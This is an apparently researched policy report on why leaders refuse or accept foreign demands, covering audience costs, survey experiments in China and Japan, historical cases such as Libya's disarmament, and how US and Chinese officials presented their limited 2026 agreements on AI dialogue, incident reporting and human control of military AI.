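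*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) showed that the standard datasets contain few real threats by democracies. The records of military disputes include many incidents in which nobody demanded anything, such as border clashes. They also count a target as resisting only if it responds with force, even though a government can resist by ignoring the demand. Downes and Sechser assembled more than 200 explicit demands backed by threats between 1918 and 2001, and found that democracies were no more successful than other states. The criticism also weakens Weeks's result, since she relied on the same kind of record.

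Selection could explain why historians find so few examples of leaders punished for empty threats. Snyder and Borghard answer that the theory needs leaders to run some risk of punishment, because that risk is what makes their threats more credible. If some leaders run it, a few should misjudge it and be punished, and historians should be able to find those cases. Defenders of the theory can also cite survey experiments in which respondents rate leaders lower for empty threats, though Snyder and Borghard doubt that real news coverage makes the broken promise so obvious.

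The critics have the stronger argument about threats. But a leader deciding whether to concede has to worry about all of c, including the punishment a hawkish public would impose even if he had never made a vow.

### Fear of the next demand

A leader who faces no threat to his power at home may still refuse to concede because he expects the other side to demand more later. In September 1938 Adolf Hitler called the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial demand in Europe. Under pressure from Britain and France, the Czechoslovak government gave up the region and the border fortifications there. German troops occupied Prague the following March.

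Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that fear of further demands helps explain why powerful states so often fail to get their way with weak ones. Military superiority makes a threat more frightening, but it also makes conceding less attractive, because giving in once shows that the target can be pushed and a strong neighbour has the means to push again. The strong state could compensate by asking for less or offering more. But it doesn't know how much the target worries about its reputation, and a state that would lose little in a war is more willing to risk offering too little.

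Reid Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that a threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it the punishment. Moving forces into place or rallying the public against the target makes a threat more convincing, but it also makes it harder to believe that the demanding state will stop. In 1998, for example, the United States adopted a law that made removing Saddam Hussein its policy, so he had little reason to think that full cooperation with weapons inspectors would end the pressure on him. Fear of his colleagues is unlikely to explain his defiance, because he had purged his elite so thoroughly.

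In the model, this fear reduces B, the benefit of conceding. Suppose the leader sees a 40 percent chance that conceding will lead to another demand, which would mean a loss of 20. The expected loss is 8, so the benefit falls from 10 to 2, as in the table's last row. He now refuses, even though a good justification has made conceding safer at home. If he puts the chance at 60 percent, the expected loss is 12 and the benefit falls to -2, so he would refuse even if no one at home could punish him.

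The two explanations call for different remedies. A leader who fears his colleagues needs something to show them, or secrecy, or time. If he fears instead that conceding will invite more demands, he needs assurance that it won't, perhaps through an exchange in stages or a guarantee from a third country. Making the concession look better will not help him much.

In practice, a leader's fear of punishment at home and fear of further demands from abroad reinforce each other. One of a hardliner's best arguments against a concession is that the foreign power will only ask for more, and the public may punish a leader who concedes because it believes that argument. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* argues that a government may accept a large audience cost today if it expects the resulting peace to last, but has much less reason to do so for a truce that will soon break down. A believable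 assurance from the foreign power therefore gives a leader more reason to risk punishment at home.

### Libya's weapons

Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya personally, with no party committee that could vote him out. On 19 December 2003 his government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. Earlier that year it had accepted responsibility and agreed to pay compensation for the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, which killed 270 people on the plane and in the Scottish town of Lockerbie.

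In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005–06), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock compare three periods of American pressure on Libya. In the 1980s the Reagan administration relied on its own sanctions and on force, including air strikes on Tripoli and Benghazi in 1986, and failed. From 1989 to 1998 sanctions became international through the United Nations, with mixed results. Secret talks, with Britain closely involved, began late in the Clinton administration, continued under George W. Bush, and led to the 2003 agreement.

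Jentleson and Whytock attribute part of the outcome to the strategy itself, which worked once Washington limited its aims to changing Libya's policies, offered something in return, and kept its threats believable. They attribute the other part to Libya's domestic politics. They argue that a country's elites can act as a "circuit breaker", stopping foreign pressure before it reaches the leader, or as a "transmission belt", carrying it to him. Elites block the pressure when they profit from isolation or rally to the leader during bombing, and pass it on when they want foreign investment and see sanctions ruining their plans.

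In the model's terms, refusing to concede had become riskier for Gaddafi by the late 1990s. Sanctions had kept out equipment for the oil industry, oil prices were low, and officials who wanted to repair the economy were arguing with old revolutionaries who wanted to continue the struggle. Gaddafi had also faced an attempted coup by army officers in 1993 and an Islamist insurgency. His elite could not easily have removed him for conceding, but it still affected his decision by changing how risky he thought refusal was.

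It is hard to say how much fear pushed Gaddafi to make the deal. Officials in the Bush administration gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and that October American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Both events probably encouraged him to finish the deal. But he had already handed over the two Lockerbie suspects in 1999, and talks had begun well before the invasion, which fits a gradual change better than a sudden fright.

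Gaddafi's fate after the deal is as important as the deal itself for understanding leaders' fear of further demands. He accepted the deal partly because the Americans and British assured him that they were not trying to overthrow him. In 2011, when he used his army against an uprising, NATO aircraft attacked his forces. North Korea's foreign ministry said in March of that year that Libya's disarmament had been a way of preparing to attack the country. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October. The NATO governments had a new reason to intervene, unrelated to the old weapons programmes, but a leader deciding whether to disarm will still notice what happened to the last one who did. The pressure that persuaded Gaddafi has since become harder to repeat.

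### Telling a real constraint from a bargaining claim

A foreign government can overestimate or underestimate the domestic pressure on the leader it is negotiating with. Leaders exaggerate their domestic troubles to get better terms. But Snyder and Borghard cite psychology research showing that people tend to see an opponent as more united than he is, and to attribute his behaviour to his character when he is really under pressure. An official who prides himself on never being fooled by exaggeration may be underestimating real pressure.

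If a leader takes political risks to overcome domestic opposition, that is a fairly good sign the opposition is real. He might dismiss a popular general who opposes the talks, or risk his own standing on an unpopular vote. A leader who is only using the opposition to get better terms would probably rather keep his opponents visible. If he controls television and lets it attack the negotiations every night, he may be producing the resistance he complains about.

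A leader's requests can also indicate why he refuses to concede. Leaders with trouble at home ask for help presenting the concession, such as softer wording, a delay until after a party congress, or a benefit for a particular group. A leader who instead asks for guarantees, or wants the other side to move first, is more likely to be worried about being cheated. If the demanding state grants the domestic help he asked for and he still refuses, domestic opposition becomes a much less convincing explanation.

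Private records, such as the Presidium notes on Cuba, are better evidence than anything said in the talks, but they usually become public only decades later. Outsiders studying a leader now in office depend on leaks and on mediators, who hear from both sides but want a deal.

The clearest test of whether hardliners are stopping a leader from conceding comes after they have lost. If he still refuses the same terms, he either agreed with the hardliners or had another reason. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) argues that rivalries end largely because the coalition supporting a leader changes, since some groups gain from the hostility and others are hurt by it.

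Even this test can give a mixed result. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. He defeated them within days, and talks with the Algerian independence movement opened at Évian the next month. The threat to him had been real, but the two sides needed another ten months to reach an agreement, partly because de Gaulle himself wanted to keep the Sahara and its oil.

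## Which justifications make the public accept a concession?

In the model of a leader's choice, a justification that cut his risk of losing office from 25 to 15 percent was enough to make him concede. Those figures were illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but political scientists can measure approval. In a survey experiment, they give everyone the same story about a leader who backs down, randomly vary the reason he offers, and compare approval between the groups. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in approval probably comes from the reason.

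### What a leader can claim

Most justifications rest on one or more of these seven claims.

| Claim | Example | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| New information has changed the case | A president learns that an invasion would cost far more lives than his generals first thought | Evidence that he knew all along |
| We have already achieved our aim | Khrushchev said his missiles had served their purpose once Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba | The danger returns |
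| The exchange is fair | Both sides withdraw missiles from near the other's territory | The other side denies its half, or never delivers it |
| A larger goal matters more | War over an island would set back the country's growth | The growth doesn't come |
| A respected third party asked us to | Eden deferred to Eisenhower over Suez | The third party seems to favour the other side |
| This is a tactical pause | We give ground now to win later | The other side hears this and stops trusting the deal |
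| Our forebears did the same | Khamenei invoked the imam Hasan's peace treaty | People remember how the story ended |

Some of these claims combine easily, as they did in Khrushchev's speech to the Supreme Soviet, but others contradict each other. Calling a deal a fair exchange, for example, implies that the leader will keep it, while calling it a pause implies that he will drop it when he is stronger.

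### New information and milder measures

Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, asked Americans to judge a president who threatened to use force and then did not. Respondents punished him less for the inconsistency when he said that new information had changed his mind, and later researchers found the same. One likely reason is that a broken threat can make a leader look incompetent, but changing a plan because the facts have changed seems sensible.

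Citing new information to justify a concession is harder for a leader in office than for a hypothetical leader in a survey. The information is often secret, so voters have to take the leader's word for it. This justification also suits a sudden crisis better than a long negotiation, because a leader who has refused the same terms for five years will struggle to name anything new he has learned.

Lin-Greenberg (2019) argues in *Backing up, not backing down* that leaders can also reduce audience costs by replacing the threatened action with something milder. He points out that leaders often impose sanctions after threatening force, but most researchers had studied leaders who made a threat and then did nothing. A leader who accepts limits on one weapon might similarly announce more money for another, although the other government may then wonder what it has gained.

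### How Chinese respondents judged a retreat

In the survey experiment closest to this report's subject, Quek and Johnston (2017, *Can China Back Down?*) described a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan to Chinese respondents in 2015. Some read only that China's leader had made concessions, and their approval served as the baseline. Others read that he had also done one of five things: promised economic sanctions against Japan instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, pointed to the cost of conflict for China's development, accepted United Nations mediation, or backed down in response to American military threats.

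Approval rose above the level the leader got for conceding with no explanation in every case except when he gave way to American threats. Then it fell below that level, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American threats meant to force a retreat could make it harder for those leaders to back down. Putnam expected this kind of backlash between adversaries.

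Chinese citizens also seem to care whether their government keeps its word. In Li and Chen's (2018) experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, participants strongly disapproved when the government failed to act on its threats and commitments, because they worried about China's international reputation. They also had several ways to express their disapproval.

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, compared reactions to different kinds of threats in two survey experiments with a total of 5,445 internet users in China. One experiment used a hypothetical dispute, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague threats that turned out to be empty, which Weiss and Dafoe call bluster. A Chinese leader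 can therefore sound angry without losing much public support if he avoids saying exactly what he will do.

Respondents also approved more of restraint when they read that it would bring success later, which is close to calling it a tactical pause. Surprisingly, reminders of past injustice by foreigners also raised approval of diplomacy. Perhaps people trust a leader who asks for patience more when he shows that he shares their grievance.

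Chinese officials have also combined tough talk with restraint in real disputes. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled largely against China in a case the Philippines had brought over the South China Sea, and Chinese media responded with a loud campaign. The political scientist Frances Yaping Wang, who studied 19 Chinese diplomatic crises over territory, argues that the campaign calmed militant opinion and prepared the way for a moderate policy, according to the University of Notre Dame's *The Dog That Barks* (2018). If she is right, a government preparing to compromise may sound much like one preparing to fight, so foreign governments can easily misread such campaigns.

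### What worked in Japan

The clearest numbers come from Japanese experiments. For *To war or not to war* (2025), Nguyen Cao surveyed 1,905 voters online in December 2021. In the scenario, China occupies part of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China also claims, as the Diaoyu Islands. The Japanese government takes a tough stance, then backs down. One group of respondents read no explanation for backing down, and five other groups each read a different one. Respondents then rated the government on a five-point scale from −2 (strong disapproval) to 2 (strong approval).

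| Reason given | Change in share approving | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 percent approve | −0.52 |
| China threatens economic sanctions | +1 point | −0.45 |
| Japan asks the UN to mediate | +14 points | −0.14 |
| China threatens war | +15 points | −0.17 |
| Retaking the island would cost many lives | +17 points | −0.07 |
| Japan takes China to an international court | +21 points | 0.08 |

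With only about 320 people in each group, chance could explain the small gaps between the four reasons that worked. It is clearer that the economic reason failed. Nguyen Cao suggests that Japanese voters may remember how their country coped in 2010, when China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that Japanese factories needed. They may also have thought that trade mattered less once Japan had lost territory.

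Going to court may have done best because the government takes action as well as justifying its concession. It gives up on retaking the island by force but still accuses China in public, and voters who think Japan has the better legal case can expect to win. Going to court resembles Lin-Greenberg's milder policies in that the government still acts. Even so, only about 42 percent approved.

The scenario seems to have mattered more than any of the reasons. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, also studied Japanese opinion about the dispute, but in their experiment China flew drones over the islands without seizing any. About 45 percent of their respondents approved of backing down without a reason, and about 60 percent did when the UN mediated. UN mediation therefore added about 15 points in this study and 14 in the other, but approval without a reason was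 24 points lower in the other study, where Japan had lost an island. The two samples may have differed in other ways. But if the lost island explains the gap, a demanding state would help the other leader more by reducing its demands than by helping him justify the concession.

Kohama and colleagues also compared opinion at home and abroad. Justifications that helped a leader with his own public also led that public to think he had done less damage to his reputation, but they generally did not improve his reputation abroad. A good justification therefore does little to help a leader who fears that a concession will invite further foreign demands.

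Many Japanese accepted a Chinese threat of war as an excuse for their government's concession, whereas American threats made Chinese respondents angrier at their leader. Japan's strong anti-war tradition may explain part of this difference. National status may explain more, because people who see their country as the equal of the one threatening it will find it more humiliating to give way. *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (The Star, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by the Carter Center and Emory University in which Chinese respondents favoured a hard line if another trade war with the United States broke out. Nick Zeller, a co-author of the survey, said the respondents think they live in "a G2 world" and expect Americans to treat them accordingly.

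*Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation that includes experiments on how the trade war might end, argues that this hard line has limits because Chinese citizens weigh economic consequences as well as the country's reputation for resolve. Their support for the government depends on the results, and in some circumstances support for hawkish policies may fall enough to give leaders a reason to back down.

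### Why the speaker matters

Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism, and in 1972 he became the first American president to visit communist China. Politicians often say that only someone like him could have gone. When a hawk calls for better relations with an enemy, voters may reason that the case must be unusually good, whereas they may think a dove would have said the same whatever the enemy had done.

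In survey experiments for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) described an American president to respondents as either a hawk or a dove, then had him either make a peaceful gesture towards China or keep the existing policy. The gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points but of the hawk by only 12, according to their summary for the political science website Good Authority. This 23-point difference is slightly larger than the effect of the best justification in Nguyen Cao's experiment. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in country and method, but it suggests that who gives the explanation may matter as much as what the explanation is.

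Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the hawks' advantage. Voters had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate, while a dove who did so only confirmed what they already thought of him. The history of American arms control is consistent with this, since dovish presidents have generally had to concede more at home to get treaties approved.

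The advantage helps only if the hawk wants a deal, and in Melnick and Smith's model of elections she may not. Foreign governments may also find a hawk's gestures harder to believe than a dove's. Mikhail Gorbachev and Willy Brandt, both doves, improved relations with old enemies, while Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's approaches to the United States failed.

A dove can gain some of a hawk's advantage by getting a hawk to speak for him. Iran's negotiators did this in 2026, when the commander of the Quds Force praised them. This is risky because the hawk can later withdraw his support and will then be the most convincing critic of the deal.

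### How far does the survey evidence carry?

Most respondents in these experiments judged hypothetical events that did not affect them. The Japanese study used a real dispute, which makes the story more familiar, but reading that Japan has lost an island is very different from seeing it on the news for a month. Respondents also answered a few minutes after reading the justification, while Khrushchev's colleagues had two years to reconsider the one he gave them.

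Online samples can also make a justification look more effective than it is. Nguyen Cao excluded people who failed an attention check, which is sensible in research, but a real leader also faces inattentive citizens, many of whom will learn that he backed down without ever hearing why.

Respondents in China may hide their disapproval. If caution raises approval by 10 points in every group, the differences between groups stay the same, but they become misleading if people are more cautious about some reasons than others. For example, the phrase "peaceful identity" echoes official language, so disagreeing with it may feel riskier than disagreeing with a leader who gives no reason. Anonymity helps, and many of Li and Chen's respondents disapproved of their government, so at least some were willing to criticize it.

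None of these experiments includes much criticism of the justification from rival politicians, though real leaders seldom speak unopposed. As an invented example, suppose a reason adds 20 points among people who hear it unchallenged but only 5 among those who also hear an opponent's reply. If three-quarters of the public hear both, the average gain is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5, or just under 9 points. Party loyalty is a further complication. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, note that earlier studies consistently found Americans of both parties disapproving of leaders who endanger the country's reputation, and ask whether this still holds in such a polarised country.

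These surveys also sample the public, but elites constrained the leader in many of the cases so far. The Presidium removed Khrushchev, and a survey of Soviet citizens could not have shown how its members would vote. Elites know more about the terms, have careers at stake and may want the leader's job. Researchers rarely survey them. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found more variety of opinion than critics of a rigid Washington consensus had feared. Yet many interviewees perceived "hawkflation" or "groupthink", and about a quarter of the survey respondents reported professional pressure.

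Such people may already accept the policy and need only something safe to say in its favour, so a justification could help them without persuading them. The officers who repeated "heroic flexibility" may have used the phrase this way. But these American professionals advise presidents and can't remove them, so their answers are weak evidence of how a Politburo would behave.

Nearly all of these experiments concern territory or threats of force. Accepting limits on a technology may feel less humiliating than losing an island, because the limits don't change the map, but they may also be harder to explain.

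### What the other side can do

In *Level II Negotiations* (2012), James Sebenius of Harvard Business School argues that a state demanding a concession needs to find out who opposes the deal in the target country and what its own negotiators could do, or stop doing, to weaken that opposition. Negotiators usually leave the other side to handle its own domestic politics.

He begins with Dominick Misino, a New York police negotiator. A young man with a loaded shotgun had barricaded himself in a building in Spanish Harlem while several hundred people watched. He wanted to surrender but was afraid of looking weak, so Misino offered to make it look as if the police had needed force. The man put down his gun and let Misino handcuff him quietly. He then screamed and struggled in the street while the crowd cheered, and two blocks away he thanked Misino.

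Diplomats need to know much more about the other side's domestic audience. In the 1990s Stuart Eizenstat, an American ambassador, negotiated with Germany over payments to people the Nazis had used as slave labour. He had known his German counterpart, Otto Lambsdorff, for about 25 years, and each told the other what his side was pressing him to do. Lambsdorff suggested that President Clinton write to Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Eizenstat said the letter led German companies to release a lot of money they would otherwise have held back. Few American and Chinese officials have that kind of friendship, and an official who spoke so frankly to a rival power about his opponents at home could be accused of disloyalty.

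The negotiation scholar William Ury offers a method that depends less on trust. In *The Maestro of Mediation*, a podcast interview from The Negotiators, he recommends imagining that the other side has said yes and writing the victory speech its leader would give. Sebenius expands this into a chart of the people the leader must convince, the main themes of the speech, the attacks the leader is likely to face and the best replies. If the demanding state can't write a believable speech, its proposal probably needs to change.

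Ury's example is Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba, which let Khrushchev say that he had saved the Cuban revolution. Kennedy gave up little by making it because, on Ury's account, he had no plans to invade. But a full chart would also have listed the likely attacks on that claim. Khrushchev's best reply to them was that the United States had agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, and he couldn't use it because the Americans kept that agreement secret.

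*Untying Hands*, by Kai Quek, who also worked on the Chinese and Japanese experiments, tests three ways a state can help an opposing leader back down from a public commitment: making a counterthreat, offering reassurance and appealing to shared norms. All three can reduce the public disapproval the leader faces for backing down. The result for counterthreats fits the Japanese evidence but conflicts with what Chinese respondents thought of giving way to American threats. A state that doesn't know how the opponent's public will react to a threat would be safer offering reassurance.

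The other side's public response can ruin a justification that would work at home. After one round of talks on the Geneva Accord, an unofficial peace plan, an Israeli participant tried to win support at home by saying that the Palestinians had given up the right of return, their claim that refugees may go back to homes in what is now Israel. Palestinians heard him too, and denials followed almost immediately. Sebenius writes that the remark damaged the plan's prospects. Praise can do similar harm, because a hawk whom the enemy calls reasonable starts to look like a dove and loses the reputation that made his support valuable.

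A gracious response to a concession can help both leaders. *Interstate Conciliation in the Shadow of Deep Historical Grievances* (Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes parallel experiments in Japan and China that varied both Japan's apology for wartime atrocities and the Chinese government's reaction. Direct apologies had a clear positive effect. The Japanese public saw them as more sincere than the Chinese public did, but also underestimated how willing Chinese people were to reconcile. The official Chinese reaction affected support for conciliation in China and support for apologising in Japan. So a target's leader may face less opposition at home if the demanding state answers his first concession warmly than if it answers with silence.

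Sebenius's longest example is German reunification. In 1990 Gorbachev was moving towards accepting a united Germany inside NATO, the American-led alliance. The KGB, conservative politicians and much of the army thought he was conceding too much. Moscow could have blocked the plan, because it had almost 400,000 soldiers in East Germany and legal rights dating from the Second World War. President George H. W. Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, wanted Gorbachev to survive politically. Bush had avoided celebrating in public when the Berlin Wall fell. In July 1990, while Gorbachev was under attack at a Soviet party congress, NATO leaders announced that nuclear weapons would become weapons of last resort and proposed a joint declaration that the two alliances were no longer adversaries. Gorbachev could then argue that Germany was joining a less threatening alliance, and ten days later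 he accepted German membership. West Germany also offered a lot of money and a limit on the size of its army, so we can't tell how much difference NATO's announcement made by itself.

### What makes a justification last

A leader has to defend a concession for years, often against people who have read the agreement, so the justification has to match the text. If the leader says the country kept its right to a technology, the agreement can't say that the country gave the technology up. Before the two sides settle the final wording, they can check for such conflicts by comparing the speeches they plan to give. If they publish conflicting summaries, opponents in each country will quote the other side's version.

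The justification also has to hold up if the terms become public. The staged struggle in Harlem worked because the crowd never learned it had been arranged. Sebenius describes union and management negotiators who already knew what terms they would reach but shut themselves in a room until the early hours, shouting and banging tables between courses of a good dinner, so that union members would think they had fought hard. A member who looked in would have had reason to reject even a fair contract. Governments run the same risk for longer and with more people involved. A leader who plans to keep part of a bargain secret would do well to prepare a public explanation for when it leaks.

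Giving opponents something they want helps most, because then they don't have to believe the leader's justification for the deal. German companies were reluctant to pay former slave labourers, but they wanted to end the lawsuits against them in American courts. In 2000 German industry and the German government agreed to contribute a total of 10 billion marks, and the US government agreed to tell American courts that dismissing such suits would serve US foreign policy interests.

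## What have China and the United States agreed on AI, and how did each explain it at home?

A leader needs a good justification for a concession, and so far neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping has conceded much on AI. They met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also reported that the two leaders had agreed on the principle that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of this restricts which models companies in either country can train or release, and neither government has accepted inspections. But the way officials presented these small steps gives some idea of what they wanted people at home to think.

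### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), confirming what Bessent had already said (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). The two governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024, when Joe Biden was president (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

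According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the 2024 talks for Beijing. It seemed to treat AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject that could help steady the whole relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington and treated AI as a matter of national security.

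In 2026 AI became part of the trade talks. Bessent met Chinese officials for the eighth round of trade consultations the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

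Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It reported no major breakthroughs.

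Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Someone involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short, so the two countries would take up specific questions in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"), the account suggested deciding which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, and which incidents a government must report and how fast. It also suggested deciding what should happen if a government fails to report one, though a penalty would go well beyond anything the two governments have announced.

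The November exchange may not have happened. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. But five days later, a photo caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session before the month ended.

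Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A binding agreement on those requirements would be the first real AI limit between the two countries.

### The military principle

Bessent listed the statement on military decisions among the trip's main achievements in a television interview on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His description of it varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

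The difference matters to an officer who has to apply the principle, because a rule about any military decision could cover a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person can react, while a rule about major operations would not cover that system or most drones. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new principle covers more than that. Nobody has published its text or explained how each country would know whether the other was following it.

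Xinhua's account of the same meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so its editors were willing to report agreements. The editors may have thought Xi's broader call for human control covered the military, or Bessent may have described a remark that both men nodded at as an agreement.

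### Two accounts of one agreement

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September announcements. The wording is almost identical, except that the announcements name the technology differently and differ slightly on the date. Officials' comments surrounding the announcements differ more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
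|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Where talks could lead | Better testing and fewer misunderstandings, but no global governance | Rules and standards for the whole world |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions | AI as a whole always under human control |
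| The two countries' roles | Rivals, with American labs keeping their lead | Two leading AI powers that share a responsibility |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than any human, so the American title makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are. According to the White House, both sides agreed to use the term. On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

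The Chinese government kept writing "AI", and "super intelligence" does not appear in the Chinese text that ChinaTechNews.com quotes or in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials may have accepted the new name only for dealings with the Americans, or the White House may have overstated what they had accepted. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had adopted his word, while readers of the Chinese press would not have known there was anything to object to. Few concessions are this easy to make, and this one worked only because no one in either country had a reason to care that the texts differed.

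The disagreement over global rules will be harder to leave vague. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, responded to the September agreement by promising that dialogue would not "drift toward global governance". He also said the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). An American opponent of the talks could quote Wang as evidence that the dialogue was leading to the global governance Kratsios had promised to avoid.

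American officials have mostly justified the talks by saying that they do not weaken the United States in the race with China. On 10 November, Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Ten days later he said that the military principle had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This argument is safe for defending an exchange of views, but it would be useless for defending a limit on American models, because a limit would affect the race and a critic could quote Bessent on why the lead matters.

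Chinese officials have instead presented the talks as the duty of a great power. Guo called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to improve how the world governs the technology, and China's government later described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Presenting the two countries as equals would help Xi if he ever had to defend a limit, because he could say both powers had decided on it together rather than that Washington had imposed it. But Chinese officials have said nothing that prepares the public for China having to stop doing anything.

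### Why did they agree so little?

This record contains little evidence of opposition at home. Neither the dialogue nor the channel needed a vote in Congress, so American opponents had no formal chance to block them. Some of the pressure on Trump favoured limits. According to ChinaTechNews.com, the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Kratsios may have been reassuring Republicans who dislike international rules, but he could equally have been stating the administration's own view.

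Less is visible in China, but an account linked to the state broadcaster posted a proposal for reporting duties with consequences for breaking them. Its editors probably would not have done so if the leadership had feared that merely discussing the idea would cause a backlash.

Distrust between the governments is much easier to see. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China has long complained that such controls hold its companies back. Each government could reasonably doubt that the other would respect a limit that could not be verified.

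But distrust can also be a reason to talk. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", a worry only for governments that distrust each other. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries can cooperate on safety in practical ways while they compete. So distrust may help explain why the two governments set up a channel for talks but went no further.

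The third possible explanation is that the leaders do not want limits, and Trump has repeatedly said he does not. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that on 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said that day that AI development should always be under human control. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

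Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen, on the day of his third meeting with Xi. He told the assembled leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports. In a Turkish report, Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI at the APEC summit in China"), he opposed "globalist" regulation instead. The wording matters because opposing "robust" regulation means rejecting strict rules of any kind, including American ones, while opposing "globalist" regulation leaves room for rules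 that Washington writes for itself.

A president's speeches are weak evidence of what he would accept in private. But leaders who use domestic opposition to get better terms usually say they want to agree and their people won't let them, whereas Trump presented the refusal as his own. He might have been trying to please supporters, though he chose to say it in front of foreign leaders who had little reason to welcome it.

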